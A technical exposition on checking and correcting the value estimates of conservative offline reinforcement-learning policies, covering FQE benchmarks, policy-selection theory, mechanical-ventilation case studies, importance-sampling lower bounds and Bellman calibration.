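For the policy that takes the rare action with probability 0.8, the ratios are 0.22 and 8, and $\lVert w\rVert$ is 2.54. If each round has an error of at most 0.05, the estimate could be off by as much as $2.54\times0.05\times10=1.27$. With a single state, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ equals $1+D(s)$, where $D(s)$ is the distance that sets CQL's penalty. FQE's guarantee is therefore weakest for the policies whose values CQL lowers most. If the policy takes an action that the data never contain, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

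### Ten tasks with 256 policies each

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large test of FQE for choosing between offline policies. The ten simulated tasks ranged from simple control problems to controlling a robot arm that sees objects through cameras and making a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom run along a corridor or jump over gaps. For each task, the researchers trained 256 policies with different networks, learning rates and training lengths, and ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value.

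The policies came from three learning methods. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) also copies them, but gives more weight to actions with high estimated values. D4PG moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values, without keeping it near the data. All three trained their critics with the same ordinary targets. None was conservative in CQL's sense, because behaviour cloning and CRR constrain the policy without lowering any Q-values.

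Paine and colleagues compared the critics' original values with those from FQE, using the same recordings for training and evaluation. The original values were too high on all ten tasks, most for D4PG and least for behaviour cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's critics predicted the highest returns for the worst policies. FQE reduced the overestimation considerably for every method, but it remained large for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

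They compared the predicted and true orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the three policies A, B and C above, it is −0.5. FQE had a higher rank correlation than the original values throughout. For policies from behaviour cloning or CRR, FQE's correlation exceeded 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks it was quite low, and so was the correlation across all three methods together.

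An engineer who can test a few policies doesn't need a perfect ranking. Regret at 5 is the difference in real return between the best candidate and the best of the five with the highest predictions. For behaviour cloning and CRR, it was usually far below the regret of picking a median policy, and often close to zero.

Paine and colleagues also tried other ways of scoring policies with a critic. Averaging the critic's values over all recorded states worked slightly worse than averaging them over starting states, and ranking by the average one-step error worked badly. They used the same FQE settings for every task and did not explore most of the alternatives. Training FQE for longer rarely hurt, but it eventually diverged for D4PG policies on the cartpole swing-up task.

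These results support using FQE to correct values that are too high. For a CQL policy, a second evaluation should usually raise the value, but the study did not test whether the second evaluation ranks these policies better than their own critics do.

The optimizer's curse also makes the winning policy's FQE value a poor forecast of its return. With 256 equally good policies and independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's FQE value would exceed its true return by an average of about 2.8 standard deviations of the error. An engineer who also wants a forecast should evaluate the winner again on recordings not used to train or select it.

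### Harder data and CQL policies

In Paine and colleagues' experiments, the policies had learned from the same data that FQE used. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Deep OPE benchmark, which lets researchers compare this easy situation with a harder one. One half uses varied recordings from the public collection RL Unplugged and policies trained offline on those recordings. The other half uses D4RL data, some of it narrow, and policies from separate online training, which may behave quite differently from the recordings. Fu and colleagues ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to establish its true value.

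The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. Even for the same robot, the choice of dataset could change the results considerably, and no evaluation method was reliable across all the datasets. For four-legged robots in mazes, no method estimated the returns accurately.

On the D4RL half, one version of FQE had the smallest average error and selected the best single policies. But importance sampling, which reweights recorded rewards by how likely the policy was to take the recorded actions, had a higher rank correlation. So a method can estimate returns more accurately and still rank policies less well. When FQE failed on the RL Unplugged tasks, it severely overestimated poor policies, which is the most damaging kind of error when choosing the policy with the highest estimated value.

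Deep OPE contains no CQL policies either, and the direct evidence about them is mixed. Zhang and Jiang first trained BCQ policies for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. No method that ranked these policies using their own critics consistently beat a random order, but ranking them by FQE worked well. They then repeated their FQE experiments with CQL policies for the same robots and got qualitatively the same results.

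Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, trained 90 CQL policies on Atari with different penalty weights and training lengths, and found that FQE's estimates correlated poorly with the policies' real scores. In another test, on Breakout and Seaquest, neither FQE nor any other selection method consistently did better than picking a CQL policy at random.

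A shortage of data may explain part of the disagreement. The 2026 test on Breakout and Seaquest had half a million recorded steps for selection, while Zhang and Jiang found that FQE typically needed about a million on Atari and became much worse with fewer. FQE did very well in the 2026 experiments on two small control problems, where the researchers made sure that the data covered every CQL candidate's actions. When it failed on those problems, it had often greatly overestimated one candidate. This suggests that how well the data cover the candidates' actions matters more than whether they were trained with CQL.

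### Choosing is as hard as estimating

If every estimate is within $\epsilon/2$ of the true return, the policy with the highest estimate is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best, so accurate estimates are enough to choose a good policy. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, choosing is also no easier than estimating, even though only the order of the policies matters.

Their proof turns any reliable selection method into an estimation method. Suppose we want to estimate a policy's return, which lies between 0 and 100. We add a first step to the task, where the options are to take a fixed reward and end the episode, or to continue to the original task and follow the policy. We then use the selection method to choose between them. If it selects the policy over a reward of 50, the policy's return is above 50, and we repeat the comparison with a reward of 75. After seven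 comparisons, the possible range is narrower than 1. The proof also allows for selection errors when the reward and the return are nearly equal.

Known limits on estimation therefore apply to selection too. With $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, any method that reliably selects a near-best policy needs, in the worst case, a number of recorded episodes on the order of

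$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\epsilon^2}$$

For two actions and 20 steps, the numerator alone is 524,288. This limit holds for any behaviour policy and applies to both conservative values and FQE. It doesn't contradict the selection argument from lower bounds, because in such a problem valid lower bounds may be so far below the best policy's return that the guarantee of losing at most $g_b$ is useless.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and some selection problems are much easier. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, even when their return is impossible to estimate. FQE can also be efficient if the data cover what all the candidates do and the network can represent their values, but the engineer has to justify these assumptions for the specific task.

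### Choosing the evaluator

FQE can help choose the settings of a training method, but it has settings of its own that must also be chosen. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*. In preliminary tests, they found that FQE often diverged on CQL policies, so the problem matters for conservative methods in particular.

Choosing the critic with the smallest squared one-step error on held-out data can select the wrong one, because chance in the environment biases this test. Suppose the first step of an episode earns nothing and leads with equal probability to one of two states. The second and last step earns 0 in one state and 10 in the other. Ignoring discounting, the correct Q-values are 5 for the first step and 0 and 10 for the second. The correct critic is off by 5 on every first step, because the next value is either 0 or 10, and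 has no error on the second, so its average squared error is 12.5. A wrong critic that outputs 5, 2.5 and 7.5 is off by 2.5 on every step. Its average squared error is only 6.25, so the test would select it over the correct critic.

The 2025 paper proposes a selection method called LSTD-Tournament, which avoids squaring. It multiplies each one-step error by the Q-value that another candidate gives to the same step, and averages the products. Each critic's score is its worst average over all the candidates:

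$$\text{score}(Q_i)=\max_k\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[Q_k(s,a)\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_i(s',a')]\big)\Big]\right|$$

In the example, the correct critic's errors of +5 and −5 on the first step cancel, so it scores 0. The wrong critic scores 6.25 when the multipliers come from the correct one, because its errors on the second step no longer cancel. The method's guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is correct, and it weakens when two candidates are nearly identical.

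Tests of this kind suit critics from FQE better than critics from CQL. In the tabular case, CQL's penalty deliberately shifts each Q-value away from its target, by +0.078 and −0.7 for the two actions in the earlier example. A test of one-step error would count these differences against the critic, even if its policy were the best. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a critic whose outputs are 100 times the optimal values has a very large one-step error, although its policy is optimal. On Breakout, their error-based method tended to select critics from early in training, probably because small values produce small errors.

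Their method did better as a second stage after FQE. On the small control problems, they used FQE to pick the top ten CQL policies, then chose the one with the smallest estimated one-step error. This was more consistent than either method alone. FQE often failed on these problems by overrating a single policy, so its top ten could still include a good policy even when its first choice was bad.

*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) uses the differences between candidates as multipliers and subtracts a penalty for large differences. Its guarantees hold even if none of the candidates is correct and some are almost identical. On a benchmark of altered Hopper simulations, its basic method had an average error of 1.78 in the estimated return, compared with 2.46 for the better version of LSTD-Tournament and 6.75 for the squared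 one-step error.

They also trained 60 FQE critics in each of 220 settings, which combined four simulated robots, five datasets for each robot and eleven policies from Deep OPE. The choice of tournament hardly mattered in these settings. The average error was between 0.59 and 0.60 of the range between the worst and the best policy's return for every tournament method, and 0.73 for the squared one-step error. Someone who knew that range and always guessed its midpoint would never be wrong by more than 0.5 of the range, so even carefully selected FQE critics gave poor estimates of the return on these data. The critics might still rank the policies correctly if the errors for all eleven were similar, but van der Laan and colleagues' main comparison measures only the size of the errors.

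## Mechanical ventilation: checking values when the policy cannot be run

Engineers can check a predicted value by running the policy on a robot or in a simulator. Testing an unproven policy on critically ill patients would be unethical, so researchers have to judge it from hospital records. Mechanical ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient, is a good example because several groups have applied CQL to it and tested the results in different ways.

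### DeepVent and its estimated survival

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepVent, a CQL policy that chooses ventilator settings. It was trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Each episode covers up to 72 hours of ventilation in four-hour steps, so the policy makes at most 18 decisions. The state consists of 36 variables, such as age, heart rate and blood test results. An action sets the volume of each breath, the share of oxygen in the air and the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out. Each setting has seven possible ranges, which gives 343 combinations.

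The final reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. Before that, smaller rewards follow changes in the Apache II score, a standard measure of how ill a patient is. The researchers trained one version of the policy with these smaller rewards and one without. They then estimated each policy's return with FQE, counting only the survival reward:

| Policy | Average value at the start of ventilation |
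|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 |
| Imitation of the physicians | 0.572 |
| CQL, survival reward only | 0.729 |
| CQL with severity rewards (DeepVent) | 0.743 |

Without discounting, the return is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ if a share $p$ of patients survives. The physicians' 0.502 would then correspond to 75 per cent survival and DeepVent's 0.743 to 87 per cent. If these values are taken literally, DeepVent would cut deaths almost by half.

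So large an effect is open to doubt, because the physicians' figure is an average of recorded returns while the others are FQE estimates. The policy that imitates the physicians should do about as well as they did, but its estimate is 0.07 higher. Either copying the physicians' most common choices works better than what they actually did, or FQE's estimates are somewhat high.

The estimates also depend on modelling choices. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues estimated DeepVent's value at 0.797, and physicians' at the same 0.502, in an earlier paper based on 19,780 ventilated patients, *Deep Conservative Reinforcement Learning for Personalization of Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*. The two papers' estimates for DeepVent differ by 0.054, about eight times the larger of their standard errors.

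### The ceiling check

No episode can earn more than 1 from the survival reward, so any predicted value above 1 must be wrong. Kondrup and colleagues used this ceiling to compare DeepVent with a policy trained by Double DQN, which has no conservative penalty. They compared the two separately for unusual patients, the quarter or so who had at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1 per cent when ventilation began.

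The Double DQN policy's average value was above 1 for familiar patients and higher for unusual ones. DeepVent's average was below 1 for both groups and hardly differed between them. The Double DQN policy often chose breaths of more than 15 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight, although the usual range is 4 to 8. DeepVent mostly chose 5 to 7.5.

However, these values came from FQE, not from the critics that trained the policies. The check therefore shows that FQE gave impossible estimates for the Double DQN policy, probably because the policy chose settings that physicians rarely used. It does not show whether CQL's own critic was conservative.

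The ceiling on Q-values depends on the rewards, and discounting lowers it. DeepVent's own critic also learned from the severity rewards, which can add at most 1 over an episode, so its ceiling would be 2 without discounting. Kondrup and colleagues trained with $\gamma=0.75$, which would reduce a survival reward 17 steps away to 0.0075. The physicians' average of 0.502 is far higher, so the evaluation probably used much less discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$, the ceiling at the start of an 18-step episode would be 0.84, and DeepVent's average would still be below it.

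As in the Hopper comparison, an average can hide violations, so it is better to count the patients whose values exceed the ceiling.

As on the Hopper tasks, an estimated value below the ceiling can still exceed the policy's real return. If only 70 per cent of DeepVent's patients would survive, its return would be 0.40. The estimate of 0.743 would be 0.34 too high, even though it is well below the ceiling of 1.

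Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the ceiling check on newer records and then tested the policies on 98 "digital twins". These are simulated patients whose lungs and circulation follow equations calibrated on data from a hospital in Aachen. The table compares the FQE estimates with how often each policy kept blood gases and airway pressure within safe limits:

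| Policy | FQE estimate | Safe limits met |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| CQL | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| CQL with a memory of earlier states and a variable penalty | 0.87 | 48.0% |

The ordinary CQL policy passed the ceiling check and had a much higher estimated return than the clinicians, but it met the safety limits less often. A good FQE value is therefore not enough to establish that a policy is safe. This doesn't prove that FQE overestimated the policy's return, because FQE estimated a return based mainly on survival and the simulation measured something else. The simulator may also be wrong. The newer method's lead over the clinicians amounts to only four of the 98 twins.

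Another warning sign is a large disagreement between two critics. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied drug treatment after stroke using a Korean registry, with CQL as the main algorithm. In about 450 training runs of several algorithms, the policies' own critics gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. FQE may be wrong too, so these ratios don't measure the error. Rhee suggests not relying on the policy's own critic alone if its estimate differs from FQE's by a factor of two or more.

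Agreement with physicians is also hard to check. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *IntelliLung* that earlier ventilation studies compared only the overall distribution of settings. A policy could match the distribution of physicians' settings and still give large breaths to patients who need small ones, and vice versa. Yousuf and colleagues instead trained a model to measure how typical each setting was for the patient's state. Of their three policies, those with higher FQE values were further from the data. These policies might be better, or FQE might be less reliable for them.

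### A lower bound without a critic

Importance sampling estimates a policy's return from recorded returns alone. It gives each patient's return $R_i$ a weight, which is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy:

$$\hat J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t^i|s_t^i)}{\beta(a_t^i|s_t^i)}$$

Suppose clinicians give setting A to half of 100 patients and setting B to the other half, and the new policy always chooses A. Each patient on A has a weight of $1/0.5=2$, and each patient on B has a weight of 0. If 40 of the 50 patients on A survive, the estimated survival rate is $2\times40/100$, or 80 per cent. If the probabilities are correct, this estimate is right on average, but it can be too high in any one dataset.

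Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned such estimates into a lower bound with a stated confidence. They first rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns then cannot be negative, but a few may be enormous, so they cap each one at a threshold $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's return. If $\bar Y$ and $S^2$ are the mean and variance of the capped returns, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

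$$J\ge\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

A low cap reduces the mean, while a high cap increases the last term. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap using a twentieth of the records and calculate the bound from the rest, because the proof requires that the cap not depend on the data used for the bound.

A test of the method used 100,000 episodes of a simulated car climbing a hill, with 20 steps each. The average weighted return was 0.191, and the 95 per cent lower bound was 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality gave a useless lower bound of about −5.8 million because it depends on the largest possible weighted return, which was about 2.5 billion, while the largest observed was 316.

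The bound remains valid even if the new policy takes actions that never appear in the data. Episodes with those actions contribute nothing to the average, and because no rescaled return is negative, their absence can only lower it.

### The number of patients it takes

If clinicians match a fixed policy's choice with probability 0.5 at each of 20 steps, only about one record in $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ matches the policy at every step. Each matching record has a weight of 1,048,576, and all others have a weight of zero. For DeepVent's 18 steps, about one record in 262,144 would match, so the chance of finding even one match among 19,780 patients would be only 7 per cent. Without a match, the estimate is the worst possible return, which is a valid lower bound for any policy.

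Suppose 87 per cent of patients would survive under a new policy with 20 decisions, and we want to show with 95 per cent confidence that this beats the physicians' 75 per cent. At the same matching rate, the formula requires roughly 580 patients whose treatment agreed with the policy at every step, and therefore about 600 million records. In a simulated advertising task with two choices at each of 20 steps, Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million visitor histories to show that a new policy was better than the old one. The website behind the simulation had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but no hospital has that many patients.

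Evaluating a policy takes fewer records if the policy has some randomness and stays close to the clinicians' choices, because its weights vary less. But weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size even in short episodes. Rhee's stroke task had only two decisions and six treatments, yet the effective sample size was 0.21 per cent of the data, so the weighted estimate was about as precise as an average over 94 of the 44,894 patients.

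Researchers often accept weaker guarantees to get a useful answer. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic, so people use normal approximations. Statistical bootstrapping, another option, repeats the estimate on many resampled copies of the data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites evidence that this can reduce the data needed by a factor of ten, though the example would still need 60 million records. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) avoids importance weights by searching for the lowest return among all Q-functions that fit the data well enough. This bound relies on assumptions about the true Q-function's shape.

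The method of Thomas and colleagues is also harder to apply to hospital data because it assumes that the behaviour policy's probabilities are known. A computer that chooses advertisements at random can record the probability of each choice, but researchers have to estimate a physician's probabilities from the charts. If each estimate is 10 per cent too low, the weight of a 20-step record is about eight times what it should be.

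### Reasons that the charts leave out

Physicians may also choose a treatment for reasons that nobody records. Suppose half the patients with the same charted state are visibly exhausted, and physicians give setting B to 90 per cent of them and setting A to 90 per cent of the others. In this invented example, B is better for both groups:

| Setting | Survival, not exhausted | Survival, exhausted | Survival in the records | Survival if all patients received it |
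|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| B | 95% | 60% | 63.5% | 77.5% |

In the records, A looks much better because most of the patients who received it were less ill. On the scale from −1 to 1, a policy that always chooses A appears to earn 0.72 but really earns 0.40. The physicians earn 0.495, so the policy appears to outperform them but actually does worse.

CQL's penalty barely helps, because it depends on how common an action is and each setting appears in half the records. With $\alpha=0.1$, Equation 2 lowers the value of always choosing A from 0.72 to 0.62, which is still 0.22 too high. An $\alpha$ of 0.32 or more would give a valid lower bound, but an engineer could not learn this from the records. The theorem's allowance for sampling error does not cover this error, which would remain even with unlimited data.

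FQE and importance sampling produce the same error if they use only the charted state. Importance sampling would give the right answer if the records included the exhaustion-dependent probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. Without them, more data only bring the supposed lower bound closer to the wrong survival rate of 86 per cent.

Analysts sometimes calculate an E-value, the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. A risk ratio is how many times as likely an event is in one group as in another. For one reward design in the stroke study, Rhee obtained an E-value of 18.37. A value this large doesn't necessarily mean the improvement is large, because Rhee's approximation uses the estimated improvement divided by its standard error, so a small but precisely estimated improvement can also produce a large E-value.

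Rhee tested this improvement again by predicting each patient's outcome from their condition on admission and subtracting the prediction from the reward. The CQL policy's estimated advantage over physicians fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rhee concludes that the original reward partly measured how ill patients were at the start, and that the evaluation wrongly counted this as a benefit of treatment.

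Subtracting a prediction made at admission lowers a fixed policy's true return and the physicians' return by the same average amount, because both start with the same patients. An exact evaluation would therefore show the same advantage before and after the subtraction. The drop in the advantage could come from errors in FQE, but Rhee also retrained the policy and removed separate reward terms for death and good recovery. Either way, the original advantage was too fragile to support a claim that the policy would help patients.

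### Rewards and time steps that misrepresent care

An accurate estimate of return is of limited use if the reward measures health poorly. Yousuf and colleagues argue that survival is a weak measure of ventilation quality because it also depends on the underlying disease and the patient's other illnesses. They instead rewarded days alive without a ventilator and keeping measurements such as blood oxygen and acidity within safe ranges. With this reward, the average Q-value in an episode had a correlation of 0.37 with how well the patient stayed within those ranges, compared with −0.04 for a reward based only on survival. A critic could therefore predict survival well, but its Q-values could still be a poor guide to whether a policy keeps patients stable during treatment.

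A simple error in the reward can be just as hard to detect. Kondrup and colleagues meant to reward improvements in patients' condition, but their printed formula gives a positive reward when the Apache II score rises, a sign that the patient is getting worse. Yu and colleagues use the opposite sign. The formula may be a misprint, but if the training code had the same error, a lower bound on the resulting return could be valid and still favour harmful treatment. A conservative penalty changes how the critic values rare actions, so it cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

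The four-hour steps also introduce error. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 10:20 and increases the insulin at 10:35. Many studies divide time into fixed windows and pair each action with measurements from the previous window. In the resulting data, the insulin increase comes before the high blood sugar, as if the treatment had caused the problem it was meant to correct. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined cases in real intensive-care records where an abnormal reading had led to a change in insulin, and found this reversal in more than 70 per cent of them.

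They also measured the effect on policies, using 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The simulator let them compare FQE's estimates with real returns, which is impossible with hospital records. When they trained CQL on data with the original timing, its policies did better than the behavior policy (the one that produced the data), and FQE's estimates were reasonably accurate. With four-hour windows, CQL's policies did worse than the behavior policy. FQE predicted that the policies trained on two-hour or four-hour windows would have returns 1.5 to 3 times the behavior policy's, but none of them did better than it.

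The size of this effect may differ in ventilation, because the simulated decisions came at random intervals, whereas physicians tend to act sooner when a patient deteriorates. But the experiment shows that an evaluation can repeat an error in the training data. CQL's penalty does not prevent this, because the distorted steps look like ordinary recorded experience. Researchers could test DeepVent for this problem by rebuilding its dataset with the original times of measurements and ventilator changes, then evaluating the same policy again.

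## Correcting the scale of a value after training

An engineer can correct a conservative critic's outputs instead of replacing the critic. If it rains on 80 per cent of the days for which a forecaster predicts 60 per cent, we can read the forecaster's 60 as 80. Predicted returns are harder to correct because hospital charts and robot logs rarely contain the return of the policy being evaluated. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) therefore compare each prediction with the reward and the prediction one step later. Their method can correct the scale of a critic's values, but it cannot separate states to which the critic wrongly gives the same value.

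### Agreement with the next step

Take all the states for which the critic predicts the same value $x$, and average the reward plus the discounted next prediction under the policy:

$$G(x)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r+\gamma\hat V(s')\mid\hat V(s)=x\right]$$

The critic is Bellman calibrated if $G(x)=x$ for every value it predicts. The calibration error is the root-mean-square difference over the recorded states:

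$$\mathrm{Cal}(\hat V)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\left[\left(\hat V(s)-G(\hat V(s))\right)^2\right]}$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the critic predicts 20 for two equally common states. The policy earns 1 in one state and 3 in the other, and both lead to states where the critic also predicts 20. The two targets are 19 and 21, which average 20, so the critic is calibrated at this value even though it is wrong about each state.

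This form of calibration concerns averages, unlike Cal-QL's reference calibration, which concerns a minimum. The true values always satisfy it, but a useless critic can too. If following the policy leaves the distribution of states in the data unchanged, a critic that outputs the policy's average reward divided by $1-\gamma$ everywhere is perfectly calibrated.

It would be more useful to know that states with a predicted value of 20 earn an average return of 20, a property van der Laan and Kallus call strong calibration. They do not pursue it because one-step records do not contain the true returns, and estimating those returns is generally about as hard as the original problem.

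### The repeated correction

The records show the behaviour policy's actions, but the calibration error concerns the evaluated policy. The method therefore uses a doubly robust target, which combines importance weights with a model of the environment:

$$Y=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\hat q(s,a)+w(s,a)\left[r+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\hat q(s,a)$ is the model's prediction of the reward plus the discounted next value, and $w$ is the ratio $\pi/\beta$. The target is right on average if either the weights or the model is right.

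In the earlier one-step example, suppose the model predicts 1.0 for both actions, although the rare one earns 1.2. The first part of the target is then 1.0. The rare action makes up a tenth of the data and has a weight of 8, so the second part adds $0.1\times8\times0.2=0.16$ on average, which brings the target to the policy's true value of 1.16. If the weight were also wrong, at 4 instead of 8, the average target would be 1.08.

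The correction uses recorded steps that the critic did not train on:

1. Compute the target for each step from the current values.
2. Fit a map from the critic's original predictions to these targets.
3. Apply the map to the original predictions to get new values, and repeat.

A histogram map divides the predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the average target in its bin. An isotonic map is the best-fitting function that never decreases. If predictions of 5, 6 and 7 have average targets of 8, 11 and 9, and each is equally common, the isotonic map outputs 8, 10 and 10. It merges neighbouring predictions whose average targets are out of order, so the engineer does not have to choose the number of bins. A hybrid version sets the bins with one isotonic fit and then keeps them fixed.

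With exact data, the method would recover the true value in the example where one state repeats. CQL gives this state a value of 6.16, but the policy's real return is 11.6. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first corrected value is $1.16+0.9\times6.16=6.70$. The value reaches 9.70 after ten rounds and 11.57 after fifty. The first increase, 0.544, equals the average penalty that CQL subtracts from the reward at each step, but the calculation does not require the penalty weight $\alpha$.

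The same correction raises the value from 10.29 to 10.38 for the policy that takes the rare action with probability 0.19. It therefore restores the true order of the two policies, as FQE does.

Each round multiplies a uniform gap by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, halving the gap takes 69 rounds, so most of it would remain after only a few. If the bins are fixed, an engineer could avoid the repeated rounds by solving the equations for all the bins at once.

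### What no map can restore

Theorem 1 separates what the correction can fix from what it cannot. In the 2026 revision of the paper, it becomes

$$\lVert\hat V-V\rVert\le\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left[\mathrm{Cal}(\hat V)+\min_\theta\lVert\theta(\hat V)-V\rVert\right]$$

The double bars denote the root-mean-square error over the recorded states. The coverage measure $C$ equals 1 if following the policy would leave the mix of recorded states unchanged, and it grows as the policy moves towards states that are rare in the data. The last term is the error that would remain after the best possible conversion of predictions into true values. It measures the information about the state that is lost in the prediction.

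Consider three equally common states of an imaginary delivery robot. The last two columns show the best maps that someone who knew the true values could choose:

| State | True value | Prediction | Best map | Best nondecreasing map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10.33 |
| Doorway | 12 | 7 | 10.5 | 10.33 |
| Corridor | 9 | 7 | 10.5 | 10.33 |
| Root-mean-square error | | 3.16 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

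An increasing map cannot put the doorway above the ramp, because the doorway's prediction is lower. No map can separate the doorway from the corridor, because both have a prediction of 7. The best nondecreasing map cuts the error by more than half, but it does so by giving all three states the same value, so the corrected values no longer distinguish the ramp from the other two states.

As with two policies, a conservative critic ranks two states correctly if their true values differ by more than their underestimation gaps do. For the doorway and the ramp, the true values differ by 2, but the gaps of 5 and 1 differ by 4. Because CQL's gap depends on the policy's distance from the data, the critic tracks differences between states when that distance is similar in every state, or when the true values differ by more than the gaps. It is least reliable when the data cover the policy's actions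 well in some states and badly in others.

An engineer can check for this problem by comparing states with the same prediction. If the average one-step error is much larger in states where the policy takes rare actions than in states where it takes common ones, no function of the prediction alone can correct both groups.

In *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, Morimura (2026) turns a similar idea into a method. The method first runs the policy for a small number of steps and trains a model to predict the critic's one-step errors. It then groups states by this predicted error instead of by the critic's value and adds a separate correction to each group, so two states that the critic values at 7 can receive different corrections. For a CQL critic, grouping states by an estimate of the penalty in each state might also be useful, though Morimura did not try this.

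### A gap of 50 with an error of 0.5

Theorem 1 divides the calibration error by $1-\gamma$, so the value error can be large even when the calibration error is small. If a critic underestimates every state by 50 and $\gamma=0.99$, its targets are too low by 49.5, so the average residual (the prediction minus its target) is −0.5. Adding 50 to every prediction would fix the critic, so it has lost no information. With $C=1$, the theorem limits the value error to $0.5/0.01=50$, which equals the actual error. For a critic like this, the theorem guarantees a value error of at most 10 only if the calibration error is at most 0.1.

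Averaging the signed residuals makes such a gap much easier to detect than squaring them. If random rewards and transitions give the residuals a standard deviation of 5, the mean squared residual is 25 for a perfect critic and 25.25 for the critic that is 50 too low, a difference that would be easy to miss in a training log. The average residual over 10,000 independent steps has a standard error of 0.05, so an average of −0.5 would be ten standard errors from zero.

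Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how poorly the size of the Bellman error indicates the error in the value. If $\Delta$ is the value error, the Bellman error is

$$\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

Errors of the same sign largely cancel in the Bellman error, as they do for the critic that is 50 too low. But if each Q-value is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, the average absolute Bellman error is about 1. The researchers proved that, with an average absolute Bellman error of 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. Critics trained on a single 1,000-step recording of HalfCheetah came close to both extremes.

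They also compared FQE with Bellman residual minimisation, which directly minimises the squared Bellman error and, unlike FQE, can do so by changing the next value as well as the current one. The evaluated policy was an expert, and the recordings came from increasingly noisy versions of it. These are the results for HalfCheetah, with the value error as a share of the average true value:

| Noise in the recordings | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | Value error |
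|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 3% | 38.96 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,375.71 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |

With the noisiest data, residual minimisation had a Bellman error 1,600 times smaller than FQE's, but its value error was twice as large. FQE had the smaller value error with noisy recordings on all five robots tested. The simulations were deterministic, so random transitions do not explain the result.

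Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose all true values are 0, and the only recorded step earns 0 and leads to a state where the data contain no action. A critic that outputs −100 for the next state and −99 for the current one has no Bellman error at $\gamma=0.99$. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that every measure based on incomplete off-policy data is subject to such failures. However, they found that Bellman error correlates strongly with value error on the policy's own data among critics trained by the same method. In that setting, Bellman error is a reasonable way to compare similar critics, but it does not measure the underestimation gap.

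### The Hopper benchmark

In their revised paper, van der Laan and Kallus tested the correction on the Hopper medium data from Deep OPE, with all eleven of the benchmark's target policies. They split the recorded episodes at random in 20 ways and trained one FQE critic for each split and policy, 220 in total. In each split, they used 60 per cent of the episodes to train the critic, 20 per cent to fit the correction, and the remaining 20 per cent to measure the errors.

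They corrected Q-values instead of state values, grouping recorded actions by their predicted Q-value. The baseline in each comparison was the same critic without a correction. For critics trained with 1,000 updates, the table gives each error as a ratio to this baseline, so a number below 1 is an improvement:

| Correction | Calibration error | Squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid isotonic-histogram | 0.787 | 1.002 |
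| Histogram | 0.874 | 1.064 |

The hybrid correction reduced the calibration error by about a fifth, making the predictions more consistent from one step to the next. But it barely improved the estimate of the policy's return, which still had 0.978 times the baseline error.

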